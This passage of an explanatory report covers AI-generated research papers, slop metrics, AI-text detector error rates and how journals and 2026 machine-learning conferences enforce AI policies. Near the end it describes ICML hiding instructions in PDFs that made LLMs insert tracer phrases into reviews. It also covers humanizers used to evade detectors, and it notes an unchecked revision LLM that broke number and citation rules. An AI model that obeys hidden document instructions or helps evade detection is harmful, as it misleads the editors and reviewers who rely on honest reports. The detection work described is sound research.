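Oh and colleagues could run a rougher version with data they already have. Their data include ratings and Pangram's estimates of the share of AI text for 691 submissions to ICLR 2026, so they could check whether slop rises with that share among papers with equal ratings. They could also check whether the 48 accepted Agents4Science papers score lower for slop than the 199 rejected ones. That result would be harder to interpret, because the accepted papers had more human input. AI did nearly all the work at every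 stage in 15% of them, compared with 23% of all submissions.

### Revising the slop away

Oh and colleagues also had an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, revise every AI paper in the benchmark for up to three rounds, using five methods. For each of the six measures, they calculated how far the revised papers' average was from the human average, then added up the six distances.

| Method | What the LLM had to work with | Total distance from human averages |
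|---|---|---|
| No revision | | 1.78 |
| Plain prompt | A request to improve the paper | 1.68 |
| Reviewer feedback | A general AI review, renewed each round | 1.48 |
| Claude Code | The request to improve the paper, plus tools for searching and editing files | 1.40 |
| Slop-aware prompt | Definitions of the faults and a list of where they occur | 2.31 |
| SciSlopHarness | Definitions and locations, plus a check of every change against the experiment records | 0.52 |

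General requests to improve a paper left most of the slop in place. The slop-aware prompt increased the total distance from the human averages because it pushed the scores for cross-section references, repetition and isolated citations far below them. The other three scores hardly changed. Many of the edits were cosmetic. In one paper, the LLM deleted a repeated sentence along with its four citations. In another, it left a claim ahead of the method it depended on and only added a pointer to the method section.

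SciSlopHarness works in rounds:

1. Software finds the remaining faults and lists up to eight of each kind, with their locations.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 edits the paper, with guidance on how to repair each fault. It has no target score and may leave a fault alone if the repair would add text that the argument doesn't need.
3. A second LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, compares each changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the experiment outputs and the code. Software then restores the old paragraph wherever the second LLM finds that these sources don't support the change.
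4. Software measures the paper again.

In one paper on faster text generation, the slop-aware prompt filled the conclusion with pointers. SciSlopHarness added one pointer, to a table of results at different threshold settings that no other section mentioned. It placed the pointer in the sentence claiming that the method was robust to the choice of threshold, and identified the settings in the table that supported the claim.

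The 63% improvement that Oh and colleagues report compares SciSlopHarness's distance of 0.52 with Claude Code's 1.40. Compared with the unrevised papers, the distance fell by 71%. SciSlopHarness had two advantages. Unlike the other methods, it could erase text from diagrams. A revised paper with no concrete example could also score 0.5 for evidence gap instead of 1 if it stated that it had none, while the human papers got no such allowance. Neither advantage explains much of the result, because SciSlopHarness's distance is still 59% smaller than Claude Code's on the other four measures alone.

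The team judged success by the same six measures and by whether numbers and citations had survived. No human reviewers rated the papers before and after. SciSlopHarness also has to leave the experiments unchanged, and these were the most common complaint about FARS. Tang and colleagues found that 93% of the reviews mentioned experimental weaknesses, often too few datasets. Better cross-references can't fix those weaknesses, so a paper can lose most of its slop and still deserve rejection.

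### When authors aim at the score

Averaged over the six measures, the AI papers scored about 0.30 higher than the human papers before the slop-aware prompt and about 0.11 lower after it. A journal that relied on the combined score would then, on average, rate the human papers as sloppier. This change took at most three rounds with a small LLM, and the team has published its code, so any author could do the same before submitting. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

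The score can improve even as the papers get worse. When Oh and colleagues removed the check against the records from SciSlopHarness, the papers scored closer to the human averages, with the distance falling from 0.17 to 0.11 (these figures aren't comparable with the totals in the table). But 23% of the rounds then broke a basic rule, such as keeping every reported number and cited work.

An editor could suspect overshooting when a paper's cross-section score is near 0, since even good human papers average far more than that. This check would catch only careless authors, because others could stop revising when they reach the human average.

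Honest revision also hides AI authorship. An author who uses SciSlopHarness as intended produces a better-organised paper that the slop measures no longer easily distinguish from a human-written one. Oh and colleagues accept this, and say that correcting a reasoning failure is valuable even if it weakens the signal of AI authorship. That position is reasonable for a journal that wants better papers, but the weaker signal makes the score a poor way to enforce a ban on AI writing.

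Even a journal that cares only about quality would need more than the score. The check that kept SciSlopHarness from inventing material relied on the project's code and experiment outputs. An editor who has only a PDF can't tell whether an author found a new example in those records or had an LLM invent it. Asking authors for the records would help, but someone would have to check them.

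## How often would a detector flag the wrong papers?

An editor with a flagged paper wants to know how likely it is that an AI wrote it. If few submissions are AI-generated, even a good detector can be wrong about half the papers it flags.

### One month of arXiv submissions

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Nobody knows how many were AI-generated, so assume 10%, which gives 4,036 AI papers and 36,327 human ones. Suppose arXiv ran a detector that catches 65% of AI papers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the rates that Oh and colleagues report for cross-section references, their best single measure. It would flag 2,624 AI papers and 1,816 human ones, so 59% of its flags would be right. About 1,400 AI papers would get through.

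For a base rate *b*, a true-positive rate *t* and a false-positive rate *f*,

share of flags that are right = *b* × *t* / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The table applies this formula to the same 40,363 papers. All the base rates are assumptions. The 99.7% and 1% rates for MELD come from its developers' own test.

| True-positive and false-positive rates | Assumed base rate | AI papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
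|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 5% | 1% | 262 | 1,998 | 12% |
| 65% and 5% | 10% | 2,624 | 1,816 | 59% |
| 65% and 5% | 30% | 7,871 | 1,413 | 85% |
| 99.7% and 1% | 1% | 402 | 400 | 50% |
| 99.7% and 1% | 10% | 4,024 | 363 | 92% |
| 99.7% and 1% | 30% | 12,073 | 283 | 98% |

At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 human papers for every AI paper, so a 5% false-positive rate produces about five wrong flags per AI paper. Even if the detector caught every AI paper, only 17% of its flags would be right.

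The right base rate depends on what the editor is looking for. unslop flagged about a third of new arXiv papers, so 30% may be reasonable for papers with a lot of AI text. Papers with no real human research behind them are surely rarer, so the 1% rows may be more realistic for an editor who wants to catch only those.

### Why test results may not hold for real submissions

Oh and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of accepted papers. Ordinary submissions include weaker papers, which tend to get higher slop scores, so the same threshold would probably flag more than 5% of human submissions. The threshold also depends on only about 20 papers (5% of 390), so by chance alone the false-positive rate on new papers of the same kind could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

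False positives are also more common in some kinds of writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research from 2023 in which detectors were especially likely to flag literature reviews, presumably because they are formal and formulaic. A journal that mostly publishes review articles could therefore have a much higher false-positive rate than average. An author whose natural style triggers a detector once will probably be flagged again.

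Some authors will also try to avoid detection, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Jonathan Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame had an LLM rewrite published abstracts, then ran the results through the humanizer Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero caught at most 4% of the humanized texts. If every AI paper in the 10% example were humanized, a detector that caught 4% of them and had a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 161 AI papers and 363 human ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

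### Two tests of commercial detectors

Patrick Traynor and colleagues concluded that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", according to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026). In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Jabarian and Imas found the best detector accurate enough for even strict policies. Their rates below use a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1.

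| | University of Florida | Jabarian and Imas |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | The five most popular commercial ones | Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and the free RoBERTa |
| Human texts | About 6,000 computer-security papers from before ChatGPT | 1,992 news articles, blog posts, reviews, novel excerpts and résumés from before 2020 |
| AI texts | LLM versions of the same papers | Matching passages from each of four LLMs |
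| Human texts wrongly flagged | 0.05% to 68.6% | Pangram 0%, OriginalityAI 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7%, RoBERTa 95% |
| AI texts missed by the commercial tools | 0.3% to 99.6% | Pangram 1–3%, GPTZero 0.3–3%, OriginalityAI 3–37% |
| Attempts to evade detection | Asking the LLM for more complex vocabulary made detection much less reliable | After a humanizer called StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all long passages, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres |

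Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of detectors. Traynor's ranges run from the best tool to the worst, and two of the five did well until the vocabulary changed. The university doesn't name those two, so its account neither supports nor contradicts Jabarian and Imas's preference for Pangram. Jabarian and Imas also found that RoBERTa, a detector trained on output from the 2019 LLM GPT-2, performed very poorly.

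Text length probably doesn't explain the poor results in Florida. The average passage length in Jabarian and Imas's study ranged from about 80 words for Amazon reviews to 970 for novel excerpts, and detectors made more mistakes on the short passages. Conference papers are far longer, which should have made the Florida test easier.

The type of text matters more to a journal. Jabarian and Imas tested no scientific papers, and a restaurant review has little in common with a methods section. Their human-written texts also came from public datasets, which detector companies may have trained their detectors on. The Florida papers are much closer to what a journal receives, but they come from only one field.

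To evade detection, one team used StealthGPT to rewrite finished text, whereas Traynor's team changed the instructions to the LLM. An author might ask an LLM for more sophisticated vocabulary to sound more academic, without trying to fool a detector. Neither team's main test covered a person's own draft with AI edits, which is the most common case in a journal.

The results are also harder to compare because companies update their detectors often. Jabarian and Imas published in September 2025, and Traynor's team presented its results in May 2026. Tests published in 2026 used at least versions 3.2, 3.3.2 and 4 of Pangram. An editor needs results for the version the journal will run.

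### Pangram's claim of one in 10,000

Pangram reports an overall false-positive rate of about one in 10,000. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, gives a rate of 0.001% for scientific abstracts, or one in 100,000, and 0.23% for recipes, the worst category. The company measures these rates on large collections of pre-ChatGPT text that it excludes from training. Emi advises against screening mathematics, very short answers and highly formulaic text.

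If the overall rate held for arXiv, Pangram would wrongly flag about four of the 36,327 human papers in the 10% example. Independent tests are consistent with the claim but too small to confirm it. Pangram flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 human passages and none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that Karr and colleagues tested. NeurIPS (2026) ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and it flagged less than half the text in every one. A detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000 would still have about a 9% chance of raising no false alarms across these 2,457 texts. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 36 human papers in the arXiv example, still far fewer than 1,816.

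The low rates also apply only to Pangram's "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a much higher false-positive rate when "mixed" labels counted as AI use too. A journal that treats "mixed" as a violation can't rely on the one-in-10,000 figure.

### Authors writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers' writing. Learners often use common words and simple phrasing, which gives their writing low perplexity. After the researchers had an AI reword the essays, the detectors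 flagged only 11.6% on average.

Those results apply to the detectors of 2023. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, responded that its tool had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Research papers are much longer than that, though many abstracts aren't. The same paper suggests that detectors may also misjudge autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

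In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test, comparing 135,389 documents by non-native writers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. The documents came from Wordvice, an academic English editing company where Jeong works. For documents from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%.

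| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank (word probabilities) | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa (classifier) | 93% | 94% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (word probabilities) | 25% | 32% |
| MAGE (classifier) | 17% | 8% |
| Binoculars (word probabilities) | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Paid human editing makes a paper more likely to be flagged as AI writing by some detectors and less likely by others. Binoculars had the lowest false-positive rate, but it also missed nearly all the recent AI text in MELD's tests, so its low rate is of little use to journal editors.

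Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so their results can't show whether any detector flags native and non-native speakers at different rates. They also didn't test Pangram or GPTZero. The old bias may have largely disappeared from the best commercial tools, but finding out would require testing them on long scientific papers by both groups.

Holzwarth and colleagues found LLM use about twice as common in biomedical papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers. If much of that is language help, detectors will flag some second-language authors who did use AI, but in a way their journal allows.

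### Why polished text looks like generated text

When an LLM polishes a paper, it can keep the ideas but replace so many words that a text detector may not be able to tell the paper from generated text.

Karr and colleagues measured the overlap using abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three new versions of each. The 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 give the cleanest comparison because the originals were written before chatbots could have helped.

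| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| LLM rewrote the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| LLM rewrote the abstract after processing the full article | 80% | 45% |
| LLM wrote a new abstract from the article alone | 97% | 84% |

Text that an LLM wrote from scratch was more likely to trigger a flag, but Pangram still flagged nearly two thirds of the abstracts that an LLM had only rewritten. On the newer abstracts, from 2023 to 2025, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of rewritten abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%.

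The instructions in this experiment went well beyond correcting grammar. The LLM had to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. When NeurIPS had an LLM only proofread or lightly copy-edit ten 100-word passages from 2022 papers, Pangram flagged none of them. But ten passages is a very small sample. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of such texts would still flag none of the ten about a third of the time.

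An author who asks an LLM to fix the grammar is therefore probably fairly safe from being flagged, but one who asks it to improve the writing may not be, even though both could honestly call this polishing.

Recent abstracts are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 15% of the unaltered originals from 2023 to 2025, with rates from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues don't call these false positives, because nobody knows which authors used AI. They link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the field's usual style can't fully explain the 27%. More AI use by recent theologians seems at least as likely an explanation.

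An honest author who gets flagged may have trouble proving their honesty. Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that writers who say editors falsely accused them are left wondering what triggered the result. The best evidence is a draft from before the AI edits, or a version history that shows how the text changed. An author who pasted each paragraph into a chatbot and saved over the old file has neither. They can still explain the argument and produce the data, which is good evidence that they did the research but doesn't establish who chose the words.

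Pangram flagged most of the rewritten abstracts but almost none of the humanized ones. Under a strict policy, someone who openly polishes a paper with AI could therefore be worse off than someone who generates one with AI and hides the traces.

### How many mistakes are acceptable?

Jabarian and Imas recommend setting a maximum acceptable false-positive rate, then comparing how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. The acceptable rate depends on what happens to the flagged papers.

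A survey of a whole field can use a fairly loose threshold, because researchers can subtract the expected false positives from the total. Noichl accepted a 1% false positive rate for the philosophy papers and worried just as much about missing AI text, since the aim was not to judge individual authors.

Rejecting papers based on a text detector takes more care, because even a nearly perfect detector can flag papers that a conference wants to keep. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, imagines a conference where 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave much of the thinking and writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A nearly perfect detector would flag almost all the papers from the last two groups and almost none from the first. The conference would want to reject only two thirds of the flagged papers, those from the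 second group.

Whether to reject on a flag alone depends on the cost of each mistake. In Jessica's model, it makes sense only if

share of flagged papers that deserve rejection > cost of rejecting a good paper / (cost of rejecting a good paper + cost of passing a bad one).

If rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as passing a bad one, a flag justifies rejection only when at least two thirds of flagged papers deserve it, and the conference is exactly at that break-even point. If the group with their own ideas grows from 20% to 25% of authors, and the group who write for themselves shrinks by the same amount, only 62% of flagged papers deserve rejection, so a flag alone no longer justifies it. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a lower false-positive rate isn't enough to determine whether flagged papers should be rejected.

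By the same rule, far fewer flags need to be right to justify asking for an explanation. If bothering a good author is only a tenth as bad as letting a bad paper through, asking is worthwhile when more than about 9% of flagged papers are bad. If every AI-generated paper counted as bad, even the weakest detector in the arXiv table would just meet that threshold, with 12% of its flags right at a 1% base rate. But arXiv would have to write to 1,998 blameless authors every month and read any replies.

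Small error rates also add up over a career. If mistakes were independent, a researcher who never used AI and submitted 50 papers would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag if the error rate were 1%, and a 0.5% chance if it were one in 10,000. If journals automatically rejected flagged papers, a 1% error rate would therefore eventually lead to wrongful rejections for a large share of honest researchers.

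NeurIPS allowed AI in its position papers only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. At first, Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text in 42.7% of submissions. It had labelled the papers in passages of 250 to 350 words, so a few AI sentences might have caused a whole passage to be flagged. With passages of about 100 words, the share of submissions flagged at that level fell to 12.7%. NeurIPS used the shorter passages, rejected 77 papers on the score alone and requested evidence for 123 lower-scoring papers. The 159 control papers make it unlikely that many of the 77 were free of AI text. The test with ten short passages is much weaker evidence that none of the 77 had used AI only for permitted copy-editing.

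## What do journals and conferences do about AI-written submissions?

NeurIPS's rule for position papers is unusually strict. Most journals let authors write with AI, provided they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Few authors disclose it, and editors who suspect undisclosed AI use often lack proof or the publisher's support. Some conferences and one journal have therefore looked for better evidence than a detector's score.

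### What publishers allow

Publishers have similar basic rules on AI use. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) cites a tracker of 50 policies from publishers and scholarly societies, current in October and November 2026. Of these, 46 prohibit naming an AI as an author, and 45 require authors to disclose AI use. Nearly all also hold the human authors accountable for the whole paper and forbid anyone from uploading an unpublished manuscript to a public AI system.

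The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors not to list an AI as an author or cite it as one. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that even an AI able to do research independently doesn't qualify for authorship, because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contribution. Pennock says the scientists who use it have to supervise it, disclose what it did and answer questions about the work.

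A paper can comply with the rule and still be provocative. Inframethodology's *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel “Co-Authored” with ChatGPT* is about a paper with a note that recognises ChatGPT as an author. The blogger accepts that the paper follows the letter of the medical editors' rule but refuses to read it because it violates the rule's spirit.

Publishers differ more on what authors must disclose and where. Blake reports that Elsevier requires a separate AI declaration just before the references and bars AI-generated images as primary research images. Springer Nature exempted language polishing from disclosure until August 2026, when it replaced the exemption with three tiers of risk. It now recommends disclosure even for lower-risk language work.

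Some rules are hard to apply. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* mentions a publisher that allows AI as a companion to the writing process but not as a replacement. If an author supplies detailed notes and lets an LLM write the sentences, the author and an editor could honestly disagree about whether the LLM was a companion or a replacement.

In August 2025, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, made undisclosed AI use grounds for retraction, according to Blake. An editor who discovers it before publication can reject the paper. Elsevier has extended its screening tool, Check Integrity, to nearly 2,000 journals, and specialist analysts examine the submissions it flags. The STM Integrity Hub, a service shared by several publishers, checks for signs of AI text, as well as copied passages and suspicious images.

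In August 2026 the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, advised against basing a misconduct finding on an AI detector alone. That is sensible given the detectors' error rates, but it means someone has to collect other evidence.

### How many authors disclose

The best evidence on disclosure at submission comes from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which requires authors to disclose AI use. It ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 peer-review comments that ten of its journals received between 2021 and 2024. According to *Nature*'s report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, suspected AI text increased in both manuscripts and reviews after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By 2024, 23% of abstracts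 and 5% of review reports contained text probably generated by an LLM. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI.

The last figure is probably a share of the authors who used AI. In that case, Pangram flagged 23 of every 100 abstracts, and fewer than six of those 23 would have come with a disclosure. If the figure is a share of all authors instead, the disclosure rate among those who used AI could be much higher, because only 23% of abstracts contained AI text.

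Those 17 authors weren't necessarily hiding much. Pangram also flags many abstracts that an LLM has only rewritten, and an author who thinks of an LLM as a better spellchecker may see nothing to declare. The *Nature* report, as quoted by Slashdot's readers, also found that editors in 2025 were twice as likely to desk-reject submissions with flagged abstracts. The editors may have been reacting to the prose, to weak research or to both.

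Disclosure is even rarer in published papers. Blake reports an analysis in the journal *PNAS* of 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which about 0.1%, or roughly 75, explicitly disclosed AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of biomedical papers from 2024 involved an LLM. The two samples cover different fields, but that could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

The *PNAS* figure is also far below AACR's, partly because AACR's is a share of AI users, while the *PNAS* one is a share of all papers. As a share of all manuscripts, AACR's could be as high as 6%. AACR also asks every author about AI use, whereas the *PNAS* analysis looked for statements in the methods and acknowledgments, so it could have missed a declaration in a separate section such as the one Elsevier requires.

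Authors have little reason to disclose that they used AI. Disclosure invites suspicion, and COPE's threat of retraction matters only if somebody notices the undisclosed use. Disclosure can still become common. In August 2026, a quarter of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, perhaps because mathematicians now regard AI help as interesting instead of embarrassing.

### What editors do when they suspect AI

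Editors often respect the people who send them AI-written work. Anna Wexler told Marketplace that it is "a little bit depressing and disheartening" to see colleagues submit articles written with AI.

Wholly generated papers may be a small part of the problem, at least in some fields. In *The unwritten and the unread*, Sag describes reading 60 to 80 submissions in a year for two academic roundtables on law. Only one seemed to be pure AI slop, but many others had what Sag took to be signs of AI drafting "in a bad way". Sag admits to not knowing how any of them were produced. An editor can easily reject a paper that is pure slop, but the others are harder to judge because each may contain a real scholar's idea.

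According to Kevin Munger, some of the three editors who declined to act on Munger's reports said that the company that owned the journal did not allow formal enforcement of its AI policy. Munger doesn't name the journals, so the companies' side is missing, but they may fear a dispute with an author whose guilt they can't prove. Munger argues, reasonably, that a clear rule nobody enforces is worse than an unclear one, since only honest authors follow it. As a short-term measure, Munger suggests running every article through Pangram and letting each journal decide what score to accept.

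Reviewers can also decline review requests or withhold comments. Munger is now much less likely to review for journals that pass suspected slop on to reviewers. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), a philosophy professor describes having to write comments for the "author" of a suspected AI paper and calls this a waste of everyone's time. One reader recommends telling the editor to reject such a paper but withholding comments that the author could feed back into the model. This saves work, but a wrongly suspected author gets a rejection with no explanation.

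Journals have few reviewers to spare. Turner's *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that rejected a paper unread because submissions had outgrown its reviewing capacity. Annual submissions to *Business and Information Systems Engineering* rose from 96 in 2010 to 602 in 2025, according to Blake. Belshaw's *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* (2026) reports that the editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expect more than 2,000 submissions this year. Belshaw objects that the editors' proposed remedies target individual authors, when the pressure to publish comes from universities and the publishing industry.

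Some publishers acknowledge that their industry is partly to blame. On 12 November 2026, more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter to keep human judgment central to the use of AI in publishing and to prioritize rigorous peer review. Mandy Hill, managing director of Cambridge University Press, said in comments quoted by Blake that people trust published content less because "some publishers" don't make rigorous review a priority. Blake adds that the infrastructure to verify the commitment is still being built, so for now the charter gives little help to editors like those Munger wrote to.

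### Asking authors about their own papers

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is trying to check whether authors understand their papers, without first establishing who wrote the words. In a first attempt in August 2026, Nihar Shah discussed seven papers with their authors. Shah asked basic questions, which the authors couldn't answer for three of the papers, and more detailed ones about the theory and experimental design, 机器之心 reports.

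Only one paper's authors answered every question. Three other papers' authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The three authors who failed the basic questions were each their paper's sole author, and two of them later emailed written answers that Pangram labelled 100% AI.

The paper whose authors answered every interview question had a serious error in one of its main conclusions. They acknowledged the error, and TMLR let them resubmit a corrected version, which it didn't allow for the other nine papers in the trial. An interview can therefore show that authors can take responsibility for a paper, but someone still has to check whether the paper is correct.

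Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight of the papers, using an LLM to help understand them. TMLR can't spend that much time on every submission. Its submissions tripled in a year, and single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. It now desk-rejects about 53% of papers, up from about 6% in 2023.

From July 2026, TMLR also limits how many papers each person can submit per year. Someone who always writes alone may submit two, and someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Counting each nine-author paper as one ninth of a submission per author would have let the second person submit 18, but TMLR wanted to avoid rewarding people for adding names. Active reviewers and editors get double the quota.

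In TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the editors announced that from January 2027 the authors of some submissions will have to take an interview before full review. An automated system called greCAPTCHA will conduct it. According to 机器之心, Shah and three colleagues designed the system to test whether authors have the knowledge to check what they contributed. It works as follows:

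1. The author uploads the paper and a statement of what they personally contributed.
2. The system generates questions from these. It may ask the author to pick out the result that the paper really reports, explain a design choice that the paper doesn't justify, explain a concept that the paper takes for granted, or name specific conditions under which the method would fail.
3. The author answers under supervision, and the system produces a report.

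The team tested the system on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. The scores distinguished researchers' own papers from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.90, which rose to 0.934 without the multiple-choice questions. Those questions alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595, because participants could find the answers in the PDF. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper before the test and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

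That is encouraging, but the lowest error rate in the study was about 20%. If it carried over to real submissions, about 20 of every 100 authors who knew their papers would fail. Some participants complained about rigid marking, and one protested that the marking scheme contradicted their answer about something they had designed. Others pointed out that they couldn't answer for a co-author's part, or worried that the test also measured English and typing speed. A second-language author might pass a text detector but fail this test.

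The test also used strangers' papers to represent papers that their authors don't understand. But someone who has spent a month supervising an AI agent will know more about the result than a stranger does, and the study can't show how that person would score. It would make sense for a TMLR editor to speak to anyone who fails before the journal rejects their paper.

Two of TMLR's other changes affect AI-written papers less directly. Each author will have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits their wider research plans, although an LLM can write this explanation too. The journal will also expect more ambitious work, and will treat a paper as a class project if a few generic prompts to an AI agent could produce it.

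### What the big AI conferences did in 2026

ICLR and NeurIPS acted against authors. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, acted against reviewers.

| Conference | Rule | How the organisers checked | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Authors must disclose AI use and must not make false claims | Detectors picked out papers for senior reviewers to examine | No total in the announcement |
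| NeurIPS, position papers | AI only for copy-editing and similar changes | Pangram scores, authors' declarations and their other submissions | 178, with another 123 at risk |
| ICML, reviewers | No AI for reviewers who had agreed to a ban | Hidden instructions in the papers | 497 |

ICLR's policy was to desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. Because detectors make mistakes, it would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. In practice, this requirement protects an author who generates a whole paper, hides the AI use and checks the references. It also makes wrongful rejections unlikely, and an author can answer a charge about a specific reference much more easily than one about style.

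The approach depends on people looking for the evidence. AI Productivity reports that GPTZero found more than 50 invented references in a scan of 300 ICLR papers, and that human reviewers had scored some of those papers 8 out of 10.

*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain blank placeholders or statements that their own results aren't real. One paper has the note "All values are simulated placeholder results" on five of its tables. Shah found the papers with an automated search and checked them by hand. Shah warns that the notes don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. A reviewer can reject a paper with made-up numbers without knowing either.

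NeurIPS relied much more on the detector. Its position paper track rejected 18.4% of submissions without a normal right of appeal. It rejected 77 on the detector score alone. It rejected another 79 because at least 80% of their text was flagged and an author had either several single-author papers or another rejected paper. A student could therefore face a stricter threshold because of a co-author's other submission.

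The remaining 22 papers had at least 50% of their text flagged, and their authors had either denied using AI or left the declaration out. Papers with the same scores were not excluded if their authors had declared some AI use, which makes this one of the few cases in which disclosure clearly helped authors. A falsely flagged paper whose author had truthfully denied using AI would also have been excluded, although none of the 159 older control papers reached 50%.

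In 123 papers, 80% to 90% of the text was flagged. Their authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule. They needed an online version history with three marked points: before the AI edits, just after the largest of them, and at submission. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

Old versions of a paper are good evidence if they exist, but NeurIPS hadn't told authors to keep them. Its call for papers had asked authors only to state how they used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS expects such records to become the default, and a requirement to keep them would be much fairer if it were announced before the deadline.

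Even this strict policy probably let some AI-written papers through to the appeal stage. When NeurIPS tested Pangram on ten position papers written by ChatGPT, it flagged more than 70% of the text in all ten, but at least 90% in only seven.

### When reviewers use AI

Reviewers are under the same pressure as authors, and many also use AI. A study of 2024 ICLR reviews, cited by Blake, estimated that 15.8% were written with help from an LLM and that 49.4% of submissions received at least one such review. The second figure is about what one would expect if each paper had four reviewers and the AI-assisted reviews were distributed at random. For the 2026 conference, Emi estimated that 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated. AI Productivity cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of researchers admitted using AI in peer review.

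An AI-written review defeats much of the purpose of sending a paper to a specialist. Blake describes such reviews as vague, generally positive and likely to miss weaknesses in the methods. Uploading a paper to a public chatbot can also breach the confidentiality its authors expect.

Some venues use AI reviews openly. Since July 2026, TMLR has added an AI review to the human reviews of every submission. It covers only whether the evidence supports the claims and makes no recommendation. Ananya (2026) reports that AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool, which is a reason to keep people in charge of the decision.

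For its 2026 conference, ICML offered reviewers two policies on using LLMs. Policy A banned them entirely. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish the finished review, but not to summarise the paper, judge its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions. Authors could require Policy A if any of them who were also reviewers were willing to follow it. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to accept the ban.

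The organisers then put an instruction in each PDF that a person wouldn't see but an LLM would process. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review, which the organisers had chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review with both phrases was very strong evidence that somebody had given the PDF to an LLM. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

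The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM. Agarwal and colleagues put this at about 1% of all reviews, but the share of Policy A reviews must be higher, since the organisers acted only on those. The trap also missed many cases. In tests, most LLMs followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove it or reword the output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

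ICML deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person reviewing on the paper's behalf had broken the ban. These rejections give authors a strong reason to choose an honest colleague to review on their behalf, but they also hurt co-authors who may have broken no rule, and they disregard the quality of the papers.

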